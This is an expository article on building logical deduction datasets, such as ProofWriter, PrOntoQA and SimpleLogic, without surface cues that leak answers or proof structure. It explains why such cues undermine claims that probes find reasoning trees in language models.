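# Designing reasoning datasets without surface shortcuts before testing whether a model follows the reasoning tree

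## Reasoning trees, probes and two kinds of leak

A reasoning tree records how an answer follows from given statements. Its leaves are the statements, its inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and its root is the answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have tried to find such trees inside language models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) read trees out of the attention patterns of two models and concluded that the models often reason in steps.

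Whether that kind of conclusion holds depends a good deal on the problems the researchers chose. If a surface feature of a problem reveals the answer, a model can be right without building a tree. Surface features can also reveal the tree itself, in which case a researcher can find the tree in a model that is not reasoning.

### A small deduction problem

Take the following five statements and a query.

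- Mira is patient.
- Mira is curious.
- Otto is curious.
- If someone is patient, then they are careful.
- If someone is careful and curious, then they are thorough.
- Query: Mira is thorough. True or false?

The first three statements are facts, which assign a property to a named individual. The two "if" sentences are rules, which let the solver draw new conclusions, and the query is the statement the solver must judge true or false. Both rules are Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B and ... then C", with a single conclusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, use the logician's term "definite clause" and treat a fact as a clause with no conditions.

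The root of the reasoning tree is "Mira is thorough". Its three children are the rule about careful and curious people, the fact that Mira is curious, and the intermediate conclusion that Mira is careful. That conclusion follows from the fact that Mira is patient and the rule about patient people. "Otto is curious" is a distractor, a statement in the problem that the tree does not use.

A solver can build this tree from either end. Forward chaining starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round yields "Mira is careful" and the second "Mira is thorough". Backward chaining starts from the query. It finds a rule that ends in "thorough", turns that rule's conditions into two smaller queries (is Mira careful? is she curious?) and continues until it reaches facts. Both methods produce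 the same tree, so correct reasoning does not require one particular procedure.

Proof depth is the number of levels of rule application in the shallowest proof, so this problem has depth two. Adding the fact "Mira is careful" would reduce the depth to one, and a query that repeats a fact has depth zero. Larger problems often have many proofs. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reports more than 3,000 for some questions in its datasets. The gold tree, which researchers use to score a recovered tree, may therefore be one of many correct trees.

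If the query is instead "Otto is thorough", no proof exists, because Otto is curious but nothing implies that he is careful. Under closed-world labels, any statement without a proof counts as false, so the answer is "false". Under open-world labels, a statement is false only if its negation has a proof, so the answer is "unknown". Tafjord and colleagues released a version of their data under each convention. Unprovable statements also need a different measure of depth, since they have no proof to measure. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) uses the depth at which the shallowest line of attempted proof fails.

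### Attention heads, probes and datasets

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and updates a vector for each token layer by layer. An attention head in a layer gives each available token a weight, with the weights summing to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The table of these weights is called an attention map, and it shows where the head "reads from", in the words of *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026).

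A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from a model's internal values. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists attention weights among a probe's possible inputs. For reasoning trees, the probe predicts which statements belong to the gold tree and how high each one is in it.

ProofWriter-style datasets consist of problems like the one about Mira, but usually longer. Clark and colleagues devised the method for creating them. They randomly generate 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derive everything that follows, choose queries, and use templates to put everything into English. Tafjord and colleagues added the proofs, which serve as the gold trees.

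ListOps-style datasets consist of nested arithmetic. *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) puts each operation in front of its list. For example, [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ] has the answer 9. The operations are maximum, minimum, median and sum modulo ten. The brackets determine the tree, whose leaves are digits and whose inner nodes are the values of the inner lists.

### From a recovered tree to a reasoning model

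The argument that a model reasons by the tree has five premises.

1. The model answers the problems correctly.
2. No procedure reaches the answers without the tree.
3. A probe recovers the gold tree from the model's attention.
4. The recovered tree is not a by-product of something simpler.
5. The model uses the recovered tree to produce its answers.

Researchers can measure accuracy and probe scores directly, but the claim that no procedure can solve the task without using the tree is about the dataset. Nangia and Bowman make this claim about ListOps when they call it a setting where "parsing is essential to success". Ruling out a simpler source for the recovered tree also depends mostly on the dataset, though partly on the probe and on what the researcher compares it with.

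The last premise is almost the conclusion itself, and anyone who could establish it outright would hardly need the other four. But it is the hardest to test, and in practice much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the others: that the model solves hard problems, that it could not have solved them without the tree, and that the tree is present in its attention.

A cue is a property of a problem that one can compute without doing the reasoning and that correlates with what one wants to predict. A shortcut is a procedure that uses cues instead of the intended reasoning to get the right output on a dataset. A label cue predicts the answer, which undermines the claim that the answers require the tree. A structure cue predicts which statements belong to the gold tree, or where in the tree they stand, so it undermines the claim that the recovered tree has no simpler source. Two toy datasets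 show that either problem can occur without the other.

### A dataset with only a label cue

Suppose a generator writes problems of this form, with fresh adjectives each time and the statements in random order.

- Mira is patient.
- Mira is curious.
- If someone is patient, then they are thorough.
- If someone is quick, then they are thorough.

Half of the queries read "Mira is thorough" and are true, while the other half read "Mira is not thorough" and are false. A model can score 100% by checking only whether the query contains "not", so its accuracy is no evidence that it built a tree.

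Yet surface cues don't reveal the tree, because both facts name Mira and both rules end in the adjective from the query. The used fact and the used rule can be identified only by the word "patient", which appears in both, and finding that match is the problem's single reasoning step. With one step, matching the words is equivalent to applying the rule, but in longer proofs the two can differ. A probe might still find the tree here if the model had learned from other text to match rules to facts, even though the model's answers could come from the word "not".

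Something close to this happens in ProofWriter. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) found that 96% of the test queries whose answer is "false" contain a negation, compared with 7% of those whose answer is "true". Answering "false" exactly when the query contains a negation scores 94.5%.

The open-world convention would explain most of this. In the original recipe, Clark and colleagues make some false queries by negating proven conclusions. They also negate half of the facts that have no proof, which gives true queries containing "not" and offsets the imbalance. Open-world labelling changes queries about unprovable facts to "unknown", so the remaining true and false queries no longer have this offset.

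The same audit also found that ProofWriter's stated depths are real, in that nearly every step of the smallest proof is required in any proof. A researcher who checked only the proofs would therefore have passed the dataset, even though a model could have scored above 94% without reading any of the rules.

Label cues can be much harder to spot than the word "not". Zhang and colleagues showed that the number of rules in a problem alone predicts its answer better than chance, because adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer.

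### A dataset with only a structure cue

A second generator writes problems like this one.

- Mira is patient.
- Otto is noisy.
- If someone is patient, then they are thorough.
- If someone is noisy, then they are hasty.
- Query: Mira is thorough.

The answer is "true". For each problem, the generator also writes a twin that swaps the conclusions of the two rules, so that patient people are hasty and noisy people are thorough. The query stays the same, but its closed-world answer is now "false". Both twins contain the same words equally often, and the generator shuffles the statements and varies the names and adjectives. No word count, number of rules or form of query predicts the answer. To answer correctly, a model has to check whether Mira meets the condition of the rule that ends in "thorough".

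But look at the gold tree of the true problem. It contains the fact about Mira and the rule about being thorough, and those are exactly the two statements that share a name or an adjective with the query. An attention head that did nothing except attend to earlier copies of the query's words would put its weight on both. It would do so even in a model that answered by tossing a coin. A probe scored on the true problems would then report a perfectly recovered tree, and the tree would be a by-product of word matching. (The false twins have no proof and hence no gold tree to score.)

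Control experiments can detect some of these by-products. Belinkov describes baselines that use the same probe, trained on a randomised version of the model, and reports that probes can decode a good deal of information even from random features. A high score therefore means little until one subtracts the baseline score.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) recovers reasoning graphs from hidden states on ProofWriter and compares its probes with three alternatives. One is given each statement without the surrounding facts and rules, another is given only lexical features, and the third is trained on shuffled labels. All three do much worse than the main probes, although the isolated statements keep some signal. These results are good evidence against explanations based on the wording of single statements. They are weaker evidence against the cue in the toy dataset, which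 is overlap between two sentences, because a probe given one sentence at a time cannot detect it.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of whether a probe has found the tree when most facts are unused. Juran and colleagues report that 85–90% of the facts in ProofWriter theories go unused, so a probe that marked every fact as a distractor would be right most of the time. Hou and colleagues instead use a score that averages over the classes.

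### Whether the model uses the tree

Even if a dataset had neither kind of cue and a probe still recovered the tree, the model might not use the tree. Researchers train a probe on the internal representations of an already trained model, so a high score shows only that those representations correlate with the tree. Belinkov makes this objection to probing in general and cites work by Elazar and colleagues. They took properties that probes had predicted well, removed them from a model's representations, and found that the model's performance on its own task did not necessarily fall by much.

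To show that a model uses the reasoning tree, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change as the tree predicts. Hou and colleagues accept this, and they switched off attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model, on the task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the heads sensitive to the size of the numbers. For the larger model LLaMA on ProofWriter, they relied instead on correlations between probe scores and the model's accuracy and robustness.

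Zhong and colleagues nudged a model's hidden states towards the gold graph as it generated an answer. On problems the model had got wrong, one nudge raised the number of correct continuations from 47 to 63 out of 363. This is evidence of a causal role, but the researchers computed the nudge from the gold graph, so it may have given the model part of the solution.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, copied activations between a model's runs on a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. For each decision they studied, such as which premise to select next, about 3% of the attention heads restored most of the clean behaviour. The method needs pairs of prompts with the same length and format that differ only in the information under study. A dataset can supply those pairs, but researchers still have to run the intervention.

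The choice of dataset still matters when researchers use an intervention. In the toy problems about Mira and Otto, switching off the word-matching head could well lower accuracy, since the model needs to read the two statements that the head picks out. A researcher who had just recovered a perfect tree from that head would be tempted to conclude that the model reasons by the tree, but the experiment would show only that the model needs to find the relevant sentences.

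## Answer priors and proof depth as cues to the label

The answer prior is the share of examples that have each answer. If one answer is much more common than the others, a model can score well without reading the problems. For example, when 80% of the queries are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 80%. Nested arithmetic also has uneven priors, since the maximum of several random digits is usually high.

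Balancing the answers across the whole dataset removes the simplest label cue, but the answers can still be skewed within subsets. For example, half of all queries may be true while nearly all queries containing "not" are false, or nearly all problems with short proofs are true. A model can then use the wording or proof length to guess the more common answer.

### Predicting the answer from part of the problem

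A partial-input test looks for such cues by training a model on only part of each problem. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe four steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher chooses a part, cuts every training and test example down to it, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. For a deduction problem, the part might be the query without its facts and rules, or a few surface counts such as the numbers of facts and rules. Neither is enough to work out whether Mira is thorough, so a score well above the answer prior means that the dataset contains a label cue.

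The test comes from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large NLI dataset. It chose the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that also received the premises.

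A successful partial-input test shows that a full-input model could ignore the context, but one has to check separately whether it does. To check this, Srikanth and Rudinger took 600 examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. On the 300 examples from SNLI, the full-input model got 76% to 90% right for five of the six possible changes of answer, but only 42% when a neutral example became an entailment.

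For the argument about reasoning trees, though, "could" is already damaging, since that argument requires that no procedure reach the answers without the tree.

### Cues that a partial-input test misses

A chance-level score on a partial-input test is harder to interpret than an above-chance score, because the full input may still contain a shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which each premise contains one of three code words and each hypothesis one of three others. They assigned three of the nine possible pairs to each answer, so each code word occurs equally often with all three answers. A model that receives only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, but one that receives both can score 100% by memorising the nine pairs.

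Real data can contain weaker versions of this. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a 15% reduction in errors. In one of the examples it had previously got wrong, the extra word was "camera", the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the model now correctly answered "contradiction". People do not normally infer anything about crying from a camera, but the children in SNLI's camera pictures tend to be smiling.

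Saparov and He (2022) ran into the same difficulty with PrOntoQA, their deduction dataset from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Its problems consist of chains of categories. A problem might state that Sally is a cat, link cats to mammals through a series of sentences, add "Every mammal is a vertebrate", and ask whether Sally is a vertebrate. In a version without distractors, exactly one sentence connects any category to being or not being a vertebrate. A model can answer by comparing that sentence with the query, ignoring which category the sentence is about. OpenAI's InstructGPT predicted the answers to this version almost perfectly.

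A query-only test could easily miss this shortcut. The generator picks with equal probability whether to ask about the proven conclusion or its negation, so if positive and negative conclusions are equally common, the query's wording alone doesn't predict the label. The facts and rules alone don't predict it either, so the shortcut works only for a model that sees them together with the query.

Saparov and He fixed the problem by adding a distractor that contradicts the relevant sentence, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", always using a new category unconnected to the rest of the problem. This removes the original shortcut but seems to leave another. "Insect" appears only in the distractor, whereas "mammal", the category in the relevant sentence, also appears in a sentence that links it to a neighbouring category. A model could find the two sentences about vertebrates, discard the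 one whose category appears nowhere else, and take the answer from the other without following the chain. This works on both problems printed in full in the paper's appendix. Linking the distractor's category to a few others of its own would remove this shortcut.

Running partial-input models during generation and rejecting every example they solve may not be enough to avoid these problems. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset built with a similar filter. BERT, a stronger model that received the full input, solved it easily.

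### The ProofWriter problems where negation misleads

A query-only test does detect the negation cue in ProofWriter, where 96% of the false test queries and 7% of the true ones contain a negation. If true and false queries count equally, answering "false" exactly when the query contains a negation scores one half plus half the difference between these shares, or ½ + ½ × 0.89 = 0.945. Juran and colleagues report that the same rule scores 0.864 on English versions of problems from TPTP, a library for testing theorem provers, and 0.773 on problems from QMLTP, a similar library for modal logic. On their other tests, it scores between 0.50 and 0.60.

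The rule of looking for "not" gives the right answer on 378 of the 400 problems in their ProofWriter test. The other 22 are cue-conflicting examples, the only ones where the rule and deduction give different answers.

Juran and colleagues used this split to compare two kinds of training data for Qwen3 language models of four sizes. One was a mixture of several types of logic problem with verified proof structure, and the other was a set of derivations in the style of FLD×2, an earlier synthetic corpus. The table shows the accuracy of the mixture-trained models minus that of the derivation-trained models, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

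| ProofWriter problems | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation gives the right answer (378) | −.08 | −.01 | −.12 | −.05 |
| Negation gives the wrong answer (22) | +.17 | −.03 | +.05 | +.10 |

The derivations look like the better training data at every size on the test as a whole, but the mixture does better at three of the four sizes on the cue-conflicting problems. There are only 22 of these problems, so a model that guessed at random would get between 7 and 15 right about 95% of the time. But the overall score is hardly better evidence about deduction, because the other 378 problems cannot distinguish a model that deduces from one that looks for "not".

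Juran and colleagues rebuilt the derivation set so that half of the examples with each answer had a negated query. The 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the new set scored .930 on ProofWriter, against .935 before, so the skew in the original training data was not the source of its high score. A researcher using ProofWriter therefore has to balance the test problems, or at least report the cue-conflicting ones separately.

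### How depth can predict the answer

Proof depth can become a cue to the label even when a researcher has tried to balance it. Unprovable queries have no proof to measure, so they need a substitute for proof depth, and different substitutes can disagree.

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) studied Horn-rule problems from a generator by Zhang and colleagues, which draws the facts, rules and query at random. They found that the number of problems falls exponentially as proof depth increases, even when every problem has the same number of facts and rules. Collecting enough deep problems therefore requires generating a great many and discarding most of the shallow ones.

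For provable queries, it makes no difference whether one measures depth forwards from the facts or backwards from the query. Vompa and Tammet give a small example that uses numbers in place of sentences.

- Facts: 0, 2.
- Rules: if 0 and 2, then 4. If 4, then 3.
- Query: 3.

Forward chaining derives 4 in the first round and 3 in the second. Backward chaining goes from 3 to 4, and then from 4 to the two facts. The depth is two in both directions. Next, we change one condition in the first rule.

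- Facts: 0, 2.
- Rules: if 0 and 5, then 4. If 4, then 3.
- Query: 3.

The query no longer has a proof. Backward chaining still goes from 3 to 4, and from 4 to 0 and 5. It fails at 5, which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, so the backward depth is two, as before. Forward chaining derives nothing because neither rule has all its conditions met, so the forward depth is zero.

Earlier work typically balanced unprovable problems by backward depth, which would make these two problems a matched pair. But a model can tell them apart without looking at the query, by checking whether any rule applies.

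In a large dataset, this turns into a correlation. Selecting provable problems with deep proofs also selects problems in which forward chaining runs for many rounds. Selecting unprovable problems with deep backward searches does not have this effect, and Vompa and Tammet found that the forward depths of these problems stayed heavily skewed towards small values. Suppose that the provable problems are spread evenly over depths zero to six, while the number of unprovable problems halves with each additional round of forward chaining. Answering "provable" whenever forward chaining lasts at least two rounds, and "unprovable" otherwise, would be right for at least five sevenths of the provable problems and about 76% of the unprovable ones, or more than 73% overall.

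Counting the rounds exactly takes some inference, so forward depth is a less superficial cue than the word "not". However, a model may only need a rough proxy, such as the number of rules whose conditions are all among the facts. Even an exact count doesn't require the reasoning tree for the query.

Balancing the unprovable problems by forward depth fixes this. Vompa and Tammet define a single "logical depth" for both answers. For a provable query, it is the round in which forward chaining first derives the query. For an unprovable query, it is the last round that derives anything new. They generated 50,000 training problems for each combination of answer and depth from zero to six. A matched pair under this scheme might look like the following.

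- Provable: facts 0 and 2. If 0 and 2, then 4. If 4, then 3. If 5, then 1. Query: 3.
- Unprovable: facts 0 and 2. If 0 and 2, then 4. If 4, then 1. If 5, then 3. Query: 3.

Forward chaining lasts two rounds in both problems, so the model can't infer the label from the number of rounds. It has to find out whether the second round produces 3 or 1.

The repair is incomplete because balancing depth in one direction can create an imbalance in the other, as in this pair, whose backward depths are now two and one. The definition of logical depth also leaves a smaller version of the original cue. In a provable problem, forward chaining may continue after deriving the query, as it does in the full version of the example above, where a third round derives another statement from 3. In an unprovable problem of logical depth two, it always stops after two rounds. Problems with many rounds in total will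 therefore still be provable somewhat more often than not. Dataset designers can check for both imbalances by running a solver in each direction and comparing the answers at each depth.

### An answer prior that reverses for longer proofs

Training a model on short proofs and testing it on long ones causes a different problem, because the answer prior can change between the two sets. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) split PITA, a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, in this way. They trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on the rest. The model has to decide whether each statement is true under every assignment of truth values to its variables.

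One part of PITA, called IMPLY, contains only statements built with "if ... then". In IMPLY, 99.0% of the training statements are true, compared with only 14.3% of the test statements, which have longer proofs. A model that had learned only the training prior, and guessed "true" 99% of the time, would score about 15% on the test.

Models that answered directly scored 34.8% on average, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. But they recognised 91.0% of the true statements and 27.1% of the false ones, an average of 59.1%. So they had learned something about the statements, but also to answer "true" far too often for the test. Models that wrote out a proof first scored 76.4%. When Tong and colleagues gave true and false statements equal weight, this fell to between 66.6% and 69.6%, depending on how outputs with no answer were treated. Equal weighting therefore reduces the advantage of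 writing out a proof from about 42 percentage points to between 7 and 11.

Mixing the short and long proofs would not remove the cue. Because the cut-off is the median, the two halves are about equal in size, and the rule "true if the proof is short" would be right about 92% of the time. A proof's length is not available to a model before the proof is written, but the model might be able to estimate it from the length of the statement.

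A plausible cause is that showing a statement to be false requires exhausting every line of proof, while proving one true can stop at the first success. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the part of PITA that allows all connectives, the share of true statements barely changes, from 35.6% to 33.6%. Counting the answers at each proof length is safer than trying to predict which datasets will have the problem.

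### Leaks that decided comparisons of training data

Juran and colleagues tested whether models learn more from deep problems than from shallow ones, and they report that a label cue often determined the result. In one early comparison, the deep and shallow training sets shared the same neutral examples, so depth alone distinguished the neutral examples from the others. The result of the comparison reversed, with scores of .78 for deep training and .45 for shallow training on problems that need 13 or more steps.

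Another comparison used true and false examples from one generator and neutral examples from a second. The generators had different styles, so a model could recognise the neutral examples by style. Models trained on this combination scored .32 on the FLD×2 test, while models trained with neutral examples in the same style as the others scored .60.

A test using only the query found a third leak. Its classifier used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and the rarer it is in other texts. The classifier scored .48, while chance is .33 with three possible answers. The leak arose because the generator's inference rules had no way to refute a general statement such as "all A are B", so a general query was never false. After Juran and colleagues added two rules for refuting general statements, the classifier scored .39 on fresh examples. This is much closer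 to chance but still above it, so some weaker cue presumably remains.

Negation was again a cue when Juran and colleagues compared two training sets whose planted proofs, the ones from which the generator built the problems, were equally long. Nearly all the proof steps were unavoidable in the deep set, while most could be bypassed in the shallow set. Training on the deep set seemed to improve results by .11 on QMLTP and .03 on two other tests. However, unavoidably deep proofs more often ended in a negated query whose answer was "false". The negation gap was .34 in the deep set and .13 in the shallow set, so a model that only looked for a negation would score .67 on the deep set and about .57 on the shallow one.

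On QMLTP, the models trained on deep problems gained .19 where the negation cue was right and lost .15 where it was wrong. If deep training had improved their reasoning, they should have gained in both cases. Juran and colleagues then rebuilt both sets so that, at each combination of answer and planted depth, half of the queries contained a negation. Over fourteen training runs, the models trained on deep problems were no longer clearly better at telling true from false on any test. The largest remaining difference was .05, on QMLTP, with an interval that reached zero.

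A test's answer prior can mislead in a similar way. Two of the tests contained no neutral problems, so a model could raise its score by answering "neutral" less often. Juran and colleagues searched for the best mixture of training problems. Models trained on the mixture they found answered "neutral" on 2% of the FLD×2 problems, compared with 12% for models trained on an even mixture. On pairs of problems that differ only in whether the listed facts are complete, the first group scored .44 and the second .68.

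### Made-up words

A pretrained language model may also have learned the answer from its pretraining text. If the query is whether a cat is a vertebrate, the model can answer from memory, even if the researcher has carefully balanced negation and depth. Statistics computed from the dataset alone cannot reveal this shortcut.

Saparov and He gave PrOntoQA invented categories. In one problem, Alex is a zumpus, zumpuses are tumpuses, and three more links lead to dumpuses, which are not hot. A model can't learn from ordinary text whether a zumpus is hot, so it has to use the sentences in the problem. PrOntoQA also generates a new hierarchy for each problem, because a model trained on a dataset where dumpuses were never hot would soon learn this as a fact.

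To measure how much real words help, Saparov and He compared three versions of the dataset. One used real categories with true relations, one used real categories with mostly false relations such as "All mammals are cats", and one used invented categories. InstructGPT did much better on the true version, where its performance did not drop when proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attribute this to the model using background knowledge to skip steps. With invented categories, InstructGPT's accuracy on five-step proofs fell to chance when the sentences came in the reverse order of the proof. Current models are far stronger, but they also have more background knowledge about real categories.

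Skipped steps matter when studying reasoning trees because a model that infers "vertebrate" directly from "cat" may never compute the intermediate conclusions in the gold tree. Familiar words might also help a probe find the tree, since "cat", "mammal" and "vertebrate" are associated in ordinary text whether or not the model is reasoning about them.

The version with false relations contradicts a model's background knowledge, whereas the version with invented words only makes that knowledge useless. A model that relied on its memory should therefore do worse on the false version than on the invented one, but InstructGPT did only slightly worse.

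Using made-up words leaves most of the other cues in place. In the problem about Alex, the distractor is "Every yumpus is hot", and no other sentence mentions yumpuses. Discarding the sentence about the isolated category gives the right answer, as it did with insects.

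## Rule counts as cues to the label and the cost of balancing them

The number of rules in a problem predicts the answer by default because of how deduction works, whereas negation and proof depth predict it only when a generator happens to tie them to it. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT, a transformer from 2018, relied on the rule count. It scored close to 100% on problems like those in its training data but near chance on deep problems of the same kind from a different generator. BERT is tiny by current standards, but newer models can learn the cue too because it is in the problems.

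### Problems that BERT can solve exactly

Zhang and colleagues called their set of possible problems SimpleLogic. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150. Each problem has at least one fact, at most as many facts as adjectives, and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule is a Horn rule with one to three conditions. The query asks whether one of the adjectives applies to Alice, and it counts as false if it can't be proved. Proof depth ranges from zero to six. The rules ignore what the adjectives mean; for example, one rule says that proud people are quaint. All problems use the same sentence templates.

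If a model fails on such problems, it might be too small. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that it carries out forward chaining. The first layer turns the text into a list of rules, treating each fact as a rule whose conditions always hold. Every later layer performs one round of inference. Three attention heads look up the three conditions of each rule, and each head returns at least 0.8 if its condition is already established and at most 0.2 otherwise. The rest of the layer adds the three values and marks the conclusion as true if the sum reaches 2.4. Three established conditions always sum to at least 2.4, while two can reach at most 2.2. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

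The base version of BERT has 12 layers, which is enough for proofs of depth ten, and the hand-built model solves every SimpleLogic problem. So parameters that solve the task exist, but training may not find them.

### Two ways to sample the same problems

Sampling uniformly from SimpleLogic would be useless for training. There are so many more large problems than small ones that over 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers to use instead.

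The rules-first sampler picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills in random facts and rules, and picks a random query. It then runs forward chaining to find the answer.

The labels-first sampler first arranges the adjectives in layers and randomly makes each one true or false of Alice. Every adjective above the bottom layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same truth value as the adjective. The sampler then adds random rules, leaving out any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts.

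Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT model on 560,000 problems from each sampler, with equal numbers at each depth. (The version published at IJCAI 2023 gives 280,000.) The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each proof depth.

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
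| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Forward chaining gives the right answer whichever sampler generated the problem, so a model that had learned it would do about equally well on both kinds of data. At depth six, however, the model trained on rules-first data scores 95.5% on rules-first problems and 57.3% on labels-first problems. The model trained on labels-first data does worst on rules-first problems at depth two, then improves as depth increases. If it were only running out of steps, it would get worse as proofs got longer, so it probably relied on some property of the problems that varies with depth.

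The labels-first sampler doesn't seem to cover the whole problem space, at least as the appendix describes it, although Zhang and colleagues write that both samplers do. In the five-statement problem about Mira, "curious" is a fact and "careful" is a derived conclusion, so they belong to different layers. The sampler would need both in the same layer to make the rule about careful and curious people the only way to derive "thorough". The rules-first test may therefore have included some structures unfamiliar to the labels-first model. This doesn't affect the more important result, the failure of the rules-first model, because the rules-first sampler can produce any problem.

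Training on both kinds of data did not solve the problem. A model trained on the mixture scored 95.6% at depth six on new problems from the same mixture, but accuracy at that depth fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first sampler so that queries had more alternative proofs on average. The IJCAI version adds that T5, another Google transformer, behaves much like BERT.

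### Why more rules make a query likelier to be true

Adding a rule to a problem may complete a proof but never invalidates one, since every step of an existing proof still holds. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

In a dataset where the number of rules varies at random, problems with many rules tend to have true queries. In the rules-first data of Zhang and colleagues, the query is true in 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts has the same effect, since a fact is a rule without conditions.

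The probability of a "true" label follows the same general trend with the number of rules in labels-first data and in uniformly sampled data, but the curves have different shapes. This would help explain why the models transferred so badly, because a model that has learned the probabilities for each number of rules in one dataset will have the wrong ones for the other.

Some cues of this kind are less obvious. Zhang and colleagues define a problem's branching factor as

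(number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules),

where the length of a rule is the number of its conditions plus one for its conclusion. Without the fact about Otto, the problem about Mira has two facts and two rules, of lengths two and three, so the branching factor is (2 + 5) / (2 + 2) = 1.75. If the second rule also requires being quick, the branching factor rises to 2, and "Mira is thorough" no longer has a proof. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a higher branching factor should make a true answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on their rules-first data.

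However, the branching factor in that dataset mostly reflects how small a share of the statements are facts. The sampler gives each rule one, two or three conditions with equal probability, so the average rule has length three, and the branching factor is roughly 3 − 2 × (facts / (facts + rules)). Across the whole dataset, a high branching factor usually means there are few facts to reason from, and the query is more often false. But among problems with the same number of facts, a high branching factor means there are more rules, and the query is more often true. For example, the query is true in 90.8% of problems with 15 facts, and in 97.5% of those whose branching factor is also between 2.65 and 2.75, which corresponds to about 85 rules. A designer who looked at each cue separately would get the direction of this one wrong for much of the data.

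### Balancing the number of rules

To remove the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for the new dataset.

1. For each number of rules, half of the queries are true.
2. Each number of rules is as common as it was before.
3. The dataset is as large as it was before.

The first condition alone is easy to meet by deleting examples with the more common answer. With 38 rules, this leaves 6,822 of 6,860 examples. With 80 rules, only about 170 of the 2,322 examples are false, so 339 remain after balancing. Problems with 38 rules go from about three times as common as those with 80 to about twenty times as common. A model trained on the balanced dataset would get very little practice on problems with many rules.

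Meeting all three conditions requires generating a larger dataset and discarding most of it. The size required depends on *m*, the share of generated examples with the rarer answer. That answer must make up half of the balanced dataset, so a sample *k* times as large must satisfy *k* × *m* ≥ 1/2, or *k* ≥ 1/(2*m*). At 80 rules, *m* is 0.073, so *k* is about 7.

Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million problems, ten times the original amount, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. This let them balance the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the total. Balancing those with up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the original data and about 200 hours, so they left the rest unbalanced.

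They then trained BERT on the balanced data. The results at depth six are below, again as percentages.

| Training data | Rules-first test | Balanced test | Labels-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model loses 7.2 points when the test no longer contains the cue, and the model trained on balanced data loses 2.6, so the balanced problems are probably a little harder. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole 7.2-point loss to reliance on the number of rules, but the difference of 4.6 points is a better estimate of how much the cue was helping.

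Balancing changes only which examples go into training, but it also raises accuracy on the labels-first data from 57.3% to 68.1%. A model trained on labels-first data gets 99.0% on that test, so balancing closes only about a quarter of the gap. The balanced data must still have contained other cues, or at least failed to teach the model a procedure that works on other data.

### The cost of balancing several cues

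Removing several cues together is more expensive. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much data they would need to balance one particular combination of values.

| Problems to balance | True queries | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| and branching factor 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Balancing requires more data with each additional cue because the cue divides the problems into smaller groups, and some of these groups have a more one-sided answer than the group they came from. By the formula 1/(2*m*), moving from 90.8% to 99.1% true requires ten times as much data, because false queries become ten times rarer. These figures are lower bounds, since other combinations of values may be even more one-sided.

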